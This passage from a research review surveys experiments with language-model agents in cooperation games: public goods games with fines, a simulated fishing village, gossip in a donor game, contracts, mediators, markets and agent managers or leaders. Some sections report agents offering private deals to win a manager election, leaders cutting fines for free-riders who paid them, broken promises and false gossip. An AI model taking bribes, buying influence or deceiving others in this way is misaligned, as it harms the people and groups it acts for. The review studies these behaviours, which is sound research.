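If players received the usual 20 tokens a round, each would have earned 200 tokens in a group where nobody contributed or punished, more than in either of these groups. The experiment shows that the agents' contributions can rise while their earnings fall, as Alsobay and colleagues found in people. It doesn't show what the agents would have contributed without fines, because all the groups could punish.

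Some fines in these games were well aimed but harsh. One DeepSeek agent paid to punish a player who had given 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15, reasoning that immediate punishment is crucial to sustain cooperation. It had taken that rule from a written summary of an earlier game.

The clearest counterexample is a model with 120 billion parameters. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained it to work in teams of copies that all receive the same reward, and tested it in a public goods game at several points during training. Across these points, average contributions ranged from 31 to 81 per cent of the endowment without punishment, but stayed between 94 and 97 per cent with it.

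This looks much more like the human pattern. The agents began generously at every stage. In the later stages, contributions collapsed when there were no fines, and in 71 per cent of those runs nobody gave anything in the final round. The option to punish prevented this collapse. Contributions from most of Bin Tareaf's models never collapsed, so fines had little to prevent.

Size is one possible reason for the difference, but the training and the details of the game differ too. The team training could have made agents more willing to contribute under the threat of a fine. If so, most of that effect must have come early, because contributions with punishment showed no trend as training went on. Running Zarov and colleagues' game on their starting model, before team training, would help separate the effect of training from that of size.

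## Imitating the successful in shared-resource and large-population simulations

People often copy whoever seems to be doing well, and this can spread free-riding as easily as cooperation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of learning in a simulated fishing village, where agents saw each other's earnings, could punish one another and voted on a common rule. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who copy the model and instruction chosen by users who earn more.

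### A lake that regrows

In the village, ten agents share a lake that holds at most 300 fish. Each round, an agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish in the lake. The same effort therefore brings in less as the lake empties. The *R* fish left after the catch then multiply:

next round's stock = *R* + *r* × *R* × (1 − *R*/300)

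The growth rate *r* is 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. The fish population grows fastest when the lake is half full. At that point, 150 fish produce 15 new ones in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per villager. If only 30 fish are left, they produce about 5 and 16, respectively.

Villagers also eat a fixed amount each round and die if their account falls below zero. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first villager dies, or after 50 rounds. Survival time is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because villagers who fish too little can starve even when fish are plentiful.

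Gupta and colleagues kept the growth rule and any payoff formula out of the prompts so that models could not simply recall the textbook answer. Each agent starts with a one-sentence personal strategy, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Take as much as you can before others do").

Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with simple rule-based agents. Each picks a random villager, inspects it with some probability, and may fine it if its catch was over the group's limit. A language-model agent instead reads a short summary of what a few random villagers did and earned, then names one to punish or none. The prompt mentions a cost to the punisher, but the published parameter list sets this cost at zero. If the language-model runs also used that value, agents would have saved nothing by second-order free-riding.

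The two kinds of agent also learn differently. Rule-based agents use the Fermi rule to copy the effort, inspection rate and preferred limit of higher earners. Language-model agents instead read about other villagers' efforts and earnings, revise their own strategy and propose a rule for the village. All agents then vote, and the winning rule appears in everyone's prompts in the next round.

### How long the lake lasted

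Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs for each starting mix of altruistic and selfish agents. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 villages often reached the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than those of any other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o villages typically lasted about 30 rounds, whatever their starting mix. The smaller models often did better with selfish agents, because altruistic ones sometimes fished too little and starved.

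In the harsh environment, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o villages lasted longer when they started with altruistic agents, while the smaller models' villages collapsed early regardless of which agents they started with. But the choice of model accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in survival, compared with 28 per cent in the rich environment, and only GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from each other.

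In the sample rules from the rich environment, the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents both began by proposing full effort for everyone. The DeepSeek-R1 agents had cut this to 0.6 by round 10, and much later added penalties and support for the poorest villagers. The GPT-4o agents lowered it in steps to 0.9, 0.8 and, in round 30, 0.6. In these samples, GPT-4o therefore cut its targets as far as DeepSeek-R1 did, but more slowly, although Gupta and colleagues write that it kept them essentially unchanged.

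### Removing punishment, the vote or peers' results

Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only from the rule-based simulation. When they switched it off in round 15, cooperation quickly collapsed and the fish ran out. This confirms that the simulated lake behaves as theory predicts, but they had deliberately chosen growth rates and fines near the border between survival and collapse, where any change has a large effect. The result is not evidence that language-model agents need punishment. All the language-model runs included the option to punish, so its effect on those agents is unknown.

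They did remove the vote and the information about peers from villages running on DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. These are the average numbers of rounds the villages lasted, across both environments and all starting mixes:

| | With a vote on a common rule | Without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see peers' results | about 23 | 17.6 |
| Agents do not see peers' results | 27.1 | 16.2 |

Gupta and colleagues do not report the figure of 23 for the complete version. It follows from their overall average of 20.98, which, judging by the sample sizes in their tests, covers all four versions. Those tests compare each version with a pool that includes it, so they do not show whether the versions differ significantly from one another.

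Voting appears to have helped villages survive considerably longer. Seeing peers' results made little difference when agents could not vote and may have shortened survival when they could. Villages of selfish agents that could vote but not see peers' results lasted 38.2 rounds on average. The vote helped some models more than others. With a vote alone, GPT-4o villages lasted 16.7 rounds and the other two models' villages 32.3.

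Learning from the successful could well be harmful here, because the highest earner in the village is likely to be the one who overfishes. A villager who fishes at full effort catches twice as much as one who fishes at half effort, and the lake is then emptier for both. Gupta and colleagues also found that agents who could see peers but had no common rule tended to follow short-term gains.

### Copying within one group or across many

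Whether imitation favours free-riders depends partly on whom agents can compare themselves with. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents in their disaster game, which has six players and a target of 120 units, copied the models that earned more.

Suppose a group that misses the target has a 90 per cent risk of losing its savings. Five players contribute 20 of their 40 units each, but the sixth skips the last payment, as Qwen3-235B usually did, and contributes 18. The group misses the target by 2 units. The sixth player can expect to keep 10 per cent of its remaining 22 units, or 2.2, and the others 10 per cent of 20, or 2. If these six agents are the whole population, the one that caused the failure has earned the most, so the others are more likely to copy it. In a larger population, agents can also see groups that reached the target, whose members kept 20 units each.

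Huynh and colleagues' results follow this logic. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, and at 90 per cent risk groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its share, at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight. At 10 per cent risk, Qwen3-235B won at both population sizes. The winners did not stay the same when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models, so the ranking of models is less certain than the effect of comparing across groups.

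The fishing village resembles the population of six, since its agents never see another village that manages its lake better.

### Strategies written as programs

Willis and colleagues keep the population at 512 and vary the size of the groups within it. To make so many agents practical to simulate, they call a model only to write strategies. The model receives the rules of a game and an instruction to be collective or exploitative, and describes a strategy in words. A second call to the same model turns the description into a short Python program, which plays without calling the model again. Developers can also read the program before anyone uses it.

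The programs play three games. The first is a public goods game in which the pool doubles. The second is a threshold game in which everybody benefits if at least half the group contributes. The third has a shared resource that recovers fully if everyone takes half the maximum, but disappears permanently if everyone takes the maximum in a single round.

A later version of the paper, from May 2026, prints the most typical public goods programs of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The selfish programs of all three models keep their tokens in the first round and contribute later only if enough others have. A group made up entirely of these programs therefore never contributes.

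The collective programs all start by contributing but differ in how they respond to a setback. GPT-5.4 Mini's program stops contributing if less than half of the group contributed in the previous round. If all members use it, one such round ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Gemini's program contributes again half the time, which gives a group some chance of recovering.

To simulate selection, Willis and colleagues give each agent a label that combines a model with an instruction. In the February version, six models and two instructions make 12 labels. Each generation, the agents play four games in random groups. The 64 highest earners keep their label and program. The other 448 copy the label of another agent, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and 10 per cent of these labels then change at random. Each of the 448 agents also receives a new program written under its label.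 A run ends when one label reaches 75 per cent of the population or after 200 generations, and the most common label wins. These are the winners in 100 runs of each combination:

| | Groups of 4: winners | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: winners | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude exploitative 100 | 20% | Claude exploitative 100 | 12% |
| Threshold | Claude exploitative 50, GPT exploitative 50 | 52% | Claude exploitative 100 | 20% |
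| Shared resource | Gemini collective 91, GPT collective 8, DeepSeek collective 1 | 73% | Claude exploitative 98, Gemini exploitative 2 | 5% |

Welfare measures a group's total earnings on a scale from 0 per cent, the lowest possible total, to 100 per cent, the highest. In the public goods game, it equals the share of possible contributions that agents made.

### Group size and the gain from cooperation

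Larger groups did worse in all three games, but in the public goods game they also had a weaker incentive to contribute. The pool always doubles, so a contributor gets back 2/4 = 0.5 of each token in a group of four but only 2/64, about 0.03, in a group of 64. Keeping this marginal per-capita return at 0.5 with 64 players would require multiplying the pool by 32. The simulations therefore don't show whether size itself harms cooperation.

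Willis and colleagues also tried tripling the pool, but only without selection and in groups whose members all used programs from the same model. The results were very similar. This is unsurprising for the larger groups, because with 64 players tripling raises the return only to about 0.05. The similarity also suggests that the programs respond little to the gain from cooperation.

Small groups are also more likely to be all-collective by chance. If half of the population has a collective instruction, a collective agent in a group of four has a one in eight chance that all three of its partners are collective too, while an all-collective group of 64 practically never forms by chance. In the shared-resource game, all-collective groups earn far more than exploitative groups, and many other agents then copy them. Willis and colleagues think this explains the collective agents' wins in that game.

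Large groups therefore make cooperation harder in these simulations, while a large population made it easier in Huynh and colleagues' calculation. The two results are compatible because, in a population of many small groups, cooperative groups have a chance to form and can then outperform other groups.

### Newer and older models

Willis and colleagues report in the February version that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when the instruction puts individual gain first. The selection runs partly fit this finding. The three most recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, won 599 of the 600 runs, 500 of them with an exploitative instruction. The three older models, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, won the other run.

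The newer models may just be better at following their instructions. Claude's exploitative programs won most often, but Claude was also the only model whose collective programs achieved the best possible outcome in the shared-resource game at every group size. A model's age is also hard to separate from its size and developer, since Mistral 7B, for example, is very small.

Other evidence contradicts a general decline in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations of Google's Flash models.

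Claude's exploitative programs no longer dominated in the May version. In public goods games with 64 players, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a selfish instruction made up only 6 per cent of the population, while selfish GPT-5.4 Mini made up 66 per cent. The cause of this reversal is unclear because Willis and colleagues changed several things between versions, including the competing models, the wording of the instructions, the information available to programs and the rule for copying.

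### The instruction and the strength of selection

In the May version, Willis and colleagues replaced each instruction with four near-synonyms, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective side. Most of these words had the intended effect. But in the shared-resource game, programs written in response to the word "collective" resembled the selfish programs more than they resembled the others on the collective side, in all three models.

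The May version also uses the Fermi rule for copying. Agents' earnings are on a scale from 0 to 1, so with a sensitivity β of 0.25 even the largest possible gap gives only a 56 per cent chance of copying the better-off agent. With β at 1 the chance is 73 per cent, and with β at 4 it is 98 per cent. The table shows how the results change with this setting:

| | Collective share, β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 | Welfare, β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
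|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, groups of 4 | 53% | 40% | 18% | 71% | 63% | 49% |
| Public goods, groups of 64 | 23% | 10% | 4% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Threshold, groups of 4 | 26% | 19% | 24% | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Threshold, groups of 64 | 24% | 9% | 3% | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Shared resource, groups of 4 | 61% | 54% | 12% | 83% | 90% | 94% |
| Shared resource, groups of 64 | 36% | 20% | 6% | 24% | 14% | 8% |

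The figures for β = 1 come from runs with 16 games per generation instead of four, which made little difference.

Stronger selection reduced the share of collective agents in every row except the threshold game with groups of four, but welfare did not always fall as well. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, welfare rose to 94 per cent as selfish Gemini programs came to make up 87 per cent of the population. Those programs evidently conserve the resource quite well, so cooperation can survive the spread of a selfish instruction.

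The welfare of about 24 per cent in the threshold game with 64 players is about what a group would score if nobody contributed. That score is above zero because the worst possible outcome is to have 31 contributors, one short of the threshold.

### What agents inherit

In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, newcomers rewrite the survivors' advice, so a mutation bias in the model could shift the whole population. No rewriting happens during Willis and colleagues' simulation, which rules out this kind of bias. Copying becomes random as β approaches zero, so varying β serves much the same purpose as Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. The collective share falls steadily as β rises, which is therefore good evidence that selection causes the decline.

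This control limits variation. The May version draws on 512 programs for each model, instruction and game, and selection can only change how many agents use each label. An agent that adopts a successful label does not copy the successful program, but receives another from the same set. If one collective program were unusually good at resisting free-riders, its success would help its label spread but not the program itself. Strategies therefore cannot be gradually refined as they were in the donor game, where the Claude agents came to put more weight on a recipient's own conduct. A version in which agents inherit the program itself and a model revises it would allow refinement, but would again need a control for mutation bias.

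What agents inherit also affects how quickly behaviour can change. In the February public goods games with 64 players, one label reached 75 per cent of the population after 14 generations on average. Labels spread this fast partly because seven eighths of the agents copy one in every generation, whereas the donor game replaces half of its agents. With groups of four, no label reached 75 per cent within 200 generations in any game.

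In the fishing village, a winning proposal applies to every villager in the next round, so a strategy doesn't have to spread from agent to agent. The village can adopt restraint or full effort almost at once. Both the DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-4o agents proposed full effort at the start. The villagers can change the rule every round, so they can correct such a mistake as long as fish remain in the lake.

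## Peer punishment compared with gossip, contracts and punishment by a leader

To stop free-riding, members of a group can pay to fine one another, but they can also warn each other about free-riders, refuse to deal with them, sign contracts or put one person in charge of punishment. Five studies from 2026 tried these alternatives with language-model agents. Only one, which simulated a marketplace, also let ordinary members fine each other, so there is little direct evidence on how peer punishment compares.

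### Gossip about who gave

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, nine agents play a donor game in which the donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5. Each pair meets only once, so no agent can return a favour directly. Over the 36 rounds, every agent is a donor four times and a recipient four times. Only the two agents in a pair see what the donor did. In the gossip condition, the recipient then posts a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent can read it for the rest of the game.

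The prompt tells agents to maximise their own long-run total, and that a unit in the next round is worth 99 per cent of a unit now. This figure is the discount factor, γ. Suppose that donors refuse anyone who has a report of refusing against them, and that agents alternate between giving and receiving. An agent that always gives can expect

−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ²).

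An agent that refuses now saves *c* but never receives anything again, for a total of zero. Giving is therefore at least as good when

γ ≥ *c* / *b*.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the threshold is only 0.2. But gossip doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if everyone else refuses to give regardless of the messages, each agent does best to refuse too. And if agents know which round is the last, backward induction rules out giving in any round.

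The strategy in the published proof also has the weakness of image scoring, because recipients report even justified refusals. A written message can avoid this by including the donor's reason for refusing.

The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs:

| Model | No known end, no gossip | No known end, gossip | Known last round, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
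| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without thinking | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with thinking | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip increased giving in all eight cases, often from no rounds to nearly every round. The study concludes that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models sometimes cooperate even when it doesn't. But DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the incentives about equally well with thinking on and off, so the contrast comes mainly from GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, which kept giving when the game had a known end. Thinking made more difference in a second game, where both partners chose at the same time. In that game, DeepSeek-V3.1 with gossip cooperated 100 per cent of the time with thinking and 68 per cent without.

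The wording of the prompts may account for part of the increase. Donors in the gossip condition read that a permanent message about them will be visible to everyone, while donors without gossip read that nobody else will observe what they do. The same problem applies to Vallinder and Hughes's reminder that others may punish. Keeping the notice about gossip but never showing donors any messages would measure the effect of the notice alone.

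Gossip worked even though some of it was false. One Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen3 agent condemned a donor who had given. When the experimenters added a scripted agent that never gave, the others helped it less and less. They also added two scripted agents that praised each other, slandered everyone else and never gave. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than this pair. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced giving unless the prompt explained what the digits meant, and several models did worse even with the explanation.

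### Why refusing costs less than fining

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* describes critical gossip as cost-free verbal punishment. The gossip itself takes no units from anyone, and the free-rider loses units only when a later donor reads the message and refuses to give. That refusal saves the donor 1 unit and denies the free-rider 5. At the usual 1-to-3 rate, where each unit spent on a fine removes three from its target, a punisher would spend about 1.7 units to take away 5. The group also loses less from the refusal, which forgoes a net gain of 4 units, than from the fine, which destroys about 6.7.

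Refusing to give to free-riders also removes the main temptation to leave punishment to others, because a donor keeps units by refusing, whereas a contributor has to spend units to fine a free-rider. The risk is that donors refuse too readily, since a bad report, true or false, gives them an excuse to keep their units.

Refusing to help a free-rider works only if people can withhold the benefit from that person alone. In a public goods game they cannot, because everyone gets an equal share of the pool. If each of four players receives 0.4 tokens for every token contributed, a contributor who withholds 20 tokens to hurt a free-rider takes 8 tokens from each of the other three players, including the two who contributed. A fine affects only its target. Peer punishment is therefore most useful where nobody can exclude free-riders from what the group produces.

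### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares four kinds of mechanism in four games. One of the games is a three-player public goods game with a return of 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0.

In the trust game, an investor and a partner choose at the same time. If the investor invests and the partner shares the proceeds, both earn 10 points, but if the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, both earn 4. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. A player earns more by going one dollar below the other player's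 price than by matching it, so prices should fall to $2 even though both players would earn more at $5.

Six models played these games with instructions to maximise their own points: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In games played once with no mechanism, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game.

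The study concludes that recent models defect with or without reasoning. However, its prompts asked every model to reason in writing before choosing, except Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off, which also defected. Li and Shirado had already found that written reasoning steps make GPT-4o contribute less, and Huynh and colleagues had found that a selfish goal has the same effect on other models. The result therefore shows that these models can pursue a selfish goal competently, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without one.

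The mechanisms changed this to very different degrees. In the table, 0 per cent is what the players would earn if everyone defected, and 100 per cent what they would earn if everyone cooperated:

| Mechanism | How it works | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The game is played once | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 59% | 99% |
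| Reputation | New partners every round, with a record of what each partner recently did | 32% | – |
| Reputation with wider history | The record also covers the partner's earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% | 100% |

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the other player 2 points. A lone defector would then end with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so each player would score higher by cooperating, whatever the other did. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegated to it, and defect for a player who delegated alone.

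The payment under such a contract deters defection as a fine does, but the points go to the victim instead of disappearing. The program also collects the payment automatically, whereas selfish players in a one-off game would have no reason to pay to fine a defector. Contracts and mediators do well partly because *CoopEval* provides free and perfectly reliable enforcement, which real groups would have to pay for.

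The last column of the table comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps. Each model's behaviour stays fixed, so the agents can't develop better strategies, and mutation bias can't explain the improvement. Under mediation, much of the gain presumably comes from losing GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate.

Reputation was much less effective in *CoopEval* than gossip was in the donor game. Agents were less cooperative towards partners who had cooperated in the previous round than towards partners with no history. The wider history didn't help either, although the difference is within the margin of error. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, a longer trace did help Claude agents. We can't yet conclude that written gossip works better than a record, because *CoopEval* and the gossip study also differ in the models they mix and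 the payoffs. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains only 2, compared with 5 in the gossip study.

### Fines in a marketplace

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested whether agents would accept a loss to punish cheats in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods, losing 1 unit of utility to do so, and gain 3 for each unit they consume of the other two. They must barter with their neighbours, and an agent can take the goods it is offered without delivering its own. Agents are prompted to care only about their own utility.

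Every version of the market allows private and public messages, and all but one add a further mechanism. In the version with fines, an agent can give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from another. The target doesn't learn who imposed the fine, but the program announces it to everyone. Ng and Shen ran each version once, for 200 rounds. They added four scripted cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The table shows the average honest agent's utility:

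| Version of the market | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees delivery | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut and form trading links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
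| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Fines between agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market with fines came last, which Ng and Shen attribute to second-order free-riding. But if nobody had used the fines, this market should have done about as well as the one with messages only. It was 129 units behind that market in the first 50 rounds, when there were no scripted cheats, and between 123 and 137 units behind in each later block of 50 rounds.

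That is a steady loss of about 2.6 units per agent per round. Each unit spent on a fine destroys 4 in total, so fines could explain the whole loss if agents spent about 0.65 units a round on them on average. The problem would then be too much punishment. Alternatively, the extra option may have distracted agents from trading, or this market may have had an unlucky run. Ng and Shen don't report the number of fines, so it is unclear whether agents were willing to pay for them.

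In the market where agents could send messages but not impose fines, honest agents earned only 11 per cent less at the end than in the first 50 rounds, even though 16 of the 34 agents were by then scripted cheats. Fines add little when agents can see, as they could here, how often each trading partner has cheated and can easily refuse to deal with that partner again.

Contracts did worse here than messages alone, although they were the best mechanism in *CoopEval*. Agents had to negotiate and sign a separate contract for each trade, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with messages only. They also broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty. Mediation may have succeeded partly because its prompt told agents that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection".

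### A manager who punishes

Assigning punishment to one agent settles who should pay for it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager with this job to a public goods game with five players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.32. Workers see only the group's total contribution, but the manager sees what each worker gave. In each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment, at the usual 1-to-3 rate, and up to 10 on rewards, which add 3 tokens for each one spent. The manager pays for both from its own earnings.

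Even a selfish manager may find punishment worthwhile. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. The manager can deter this by spending 5 tokens to remove 15 from the worker. If the worker then contributes fully, the manager earns 6.4 more tokens in every later round and recovers the 5 tokens in the first. But the manager's budget is enough to deter only two such workers at a time, so a manager facing four free-riders could not make contributing worthwhile for all of them.

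In Seyedin and colleagues' experiments, adding a manager to groups that run on a single model achieved little beyond what messages had. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 per cent of cases on their own, 95 per cent with messages, and 100 per cent with both messages and a manager. Qwen Plus agents contributed in 62 per cent of cases with messages alone and in 56 to 76 per cent with a manager as well. The paper emphasises Grok's rise from 16 to 100 per cent, but that comparison includes the effect of messages.

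The results also vary a lot by chance. Two of the experiments include the same condition, in which agents have neither a manager nor messages. DeepSeek V3 agents contributed in 64 per cent of cases in one experiment and 97 per cent in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents contributed in 96 and 55.5 per cent of cases in the same two experiments, respectively.

Mixed groups provide better evidence that a manager affects contributions. Each combined five of the six models, and all could exchange messages. With an elected manager, agents contributed something in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Without one, the rate was 80.5 to 90 per cent in the five groups that included Qwen and 99.5 per cent in the group that did not. Where Qwen and Grok were both present, their contributions declined towards zero by round 20. A single Qwen agent among four Claude agents kept contributing without a manager. Each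 unmanaged group had only two trials, but the lower rate in all five groups with Qwen suggests that a manager can help when a group contains several potential free-riders.

It is unclear how much the managers punished. In games where one model managed four workers running on another model, Seyedin and colleagues list no punishments or rewards, yet workers contributed in at least 91 per cent of cases. If the list is complete, either the threat of punishment was enough or it made no difference. But the list may be incomplete, because one of these groups gained 1,520 tokens over 20 rounds, more than the 1,200 that full contributions alone would have brought.

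### What managers do to keep the job

Agents have reason to compete for a position with power over others' earnings. Seyedin and colleagues held an election for manager every five rounds and counted private messages that offered a deal. When the manager had no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen sent such messages, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 decisions. When the manager received 5 extra tokens a round, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also began to offer deals, but GPT-4o still offered none.

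It is less clear whether this amounts to corruption. In Claude's sample message, the candidate promises to reward cooperators and asks for the recipient's vote, which is close to an ordinary campaign pledge. In Qwen's, the sender proposes that both agents contribute 10 tokens and doesn't mention a vote. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the categories against human judgment.

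Groups running on one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only four of 48. Most of these groups were already cooperating, so voters had little reason for a change, and the low turnover need not mean that elections failed. Testing whether agents remove a bad manager would require a manager scripted to punish contributors.

When workers no longer learned who had punished them or why, some models broke more promises about their contributions. The rate rose from zero to 2 per cent for Claude, 2.4 for GPT-4o and 4.3 for Grok. These changes are small, and workers could still guess who had punished them because only the manager could punish.

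### A leader who accepts payments

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, let members of a group pay the leader who decides their fines. They adapted the game from an experiment with people by Muthukrishna and others. Five agents each receive 10 points per round, and one of them leads for all 15 rounds. The leader can impose fines up to a limit for the whole group, and the deducted points disappear. Imposing a fine costs the leader nothing, which removes the second-order free-rider problem.

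Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, at returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All agents had the goal of maximising their own earnings. Some leaders were also responsible for the group's earnings, and some were to put the group's earnings first if the two goals conflicted. In some games, members could offer the leader points with a private note. The leader could accept the points and still fine the sender.

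GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free-riders much less if they had offered a payment:

| Leader's instructions | Average fine, free-riders who offered nothing | Average fine, free-riders who offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

At a return of 0.5, a member gains 5 points by keeping all 10 instead of contributing them. A fine of 7.7 points more than cancels this gain, but a member who offers the selfish leader 1 point and pays a fine of 1.8 still gains 2.2. The leaders responsible for the group fined too lightly to deter a member from keeping all 10 points, even when they were offered no payment.

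Members chose whether to offer payments, so the difference in fines may partly reflect when they offered them. For example, they may have offered more often in games where the leader had less power to fine. A stricter test would use a scripted free-rider that is randomly assigned to pay or not.

Allowing payments reduced group earnings by between 5.5 and 8.4 per cent in the Luna groups. Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever offered payments, and their leaders tended to impose heavier fines on those who did. Yet when the Haiku leaders' only goal was their own earnings, contributions fell, fines rose and the groups earned 11.5 per cent less once payments were possible. Since hardly anyone offered payments, the change in the rules, or in the prompt that described them, was apparently enough to alter behaviour.

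When all members chose freely, publishing everyone's contributions, offers to the leader and fines made no reliable difference to earnings in four of the six combinations of model and leader instructions. It lowered earnings by 7.3 per cent with Luna leaders told to be selfish and raised them by 9.1 per cent with Haiku leaders told to put the group first.

Publication did more harm when the group contained a scripted member that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. With Luna leaders who were selfish or had divided responsibilities, the other members' contributions then fell by about half. Earnings fell significantly in five of the six combinations. Members saw the scripted member's contributions, its payments and the leader's response together, so it is unclear which discouraged them. In Haiku groups, where leaders were not generally lenient toward members who paid,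 seeing somebody contribute nothing may have been enough to discourage the others.

With both the scripted free-rider and publication, Haiku groups earned only 56 to 58 points per round. They would have earned 50 with no contributions and no fines. Baltaji and Varshney conclude that Haiku leaders punished more than was good for the group. Peer punishment costs the punisher, which is a reason not to overdo it. A leader who fines for free and cares only about its own earnings has a reason to hold back only if fines make members contribute less.

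All of these groups had a leader who could fine members, so the experiment can't show whether having a leader raised contributions. Comparing them with groups that had no punishment, and with groups whose members could fine each other, would show whether a leader is worth the risk of corruption.

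## What accounts for the differences between models

Models that receive the same rules often behave very differently. Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. In the ten games that involve cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of pure coordination, where the two players' choices matched in 62 to 85 per cent of rounds.

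Opus 4.6 cooperated 48 times as often as GPT-5 Nano, largely because GPT-5 Nano cooperated so rarely. Opus 4.6 cooperated 11 times as often as GPT-5 Mini, the second-lowest model at 6.3 per cent. The top and bottom models also had different partners. Nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), with one trial each. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another, with five trials per pairing. GPT-5 Nano's partners can't explain its low rate, though, because it cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even when its partner had just cooperated.

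A model's cooperation rate in one game is a poor guide to its rate in another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94 per cent of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, the most of any model, but cooperated only 20 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Qwen3-4B contributed everything in the public goods game but never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-32B was contributing nothing by the end of the public goods game, yet it cooperated in 95 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds.

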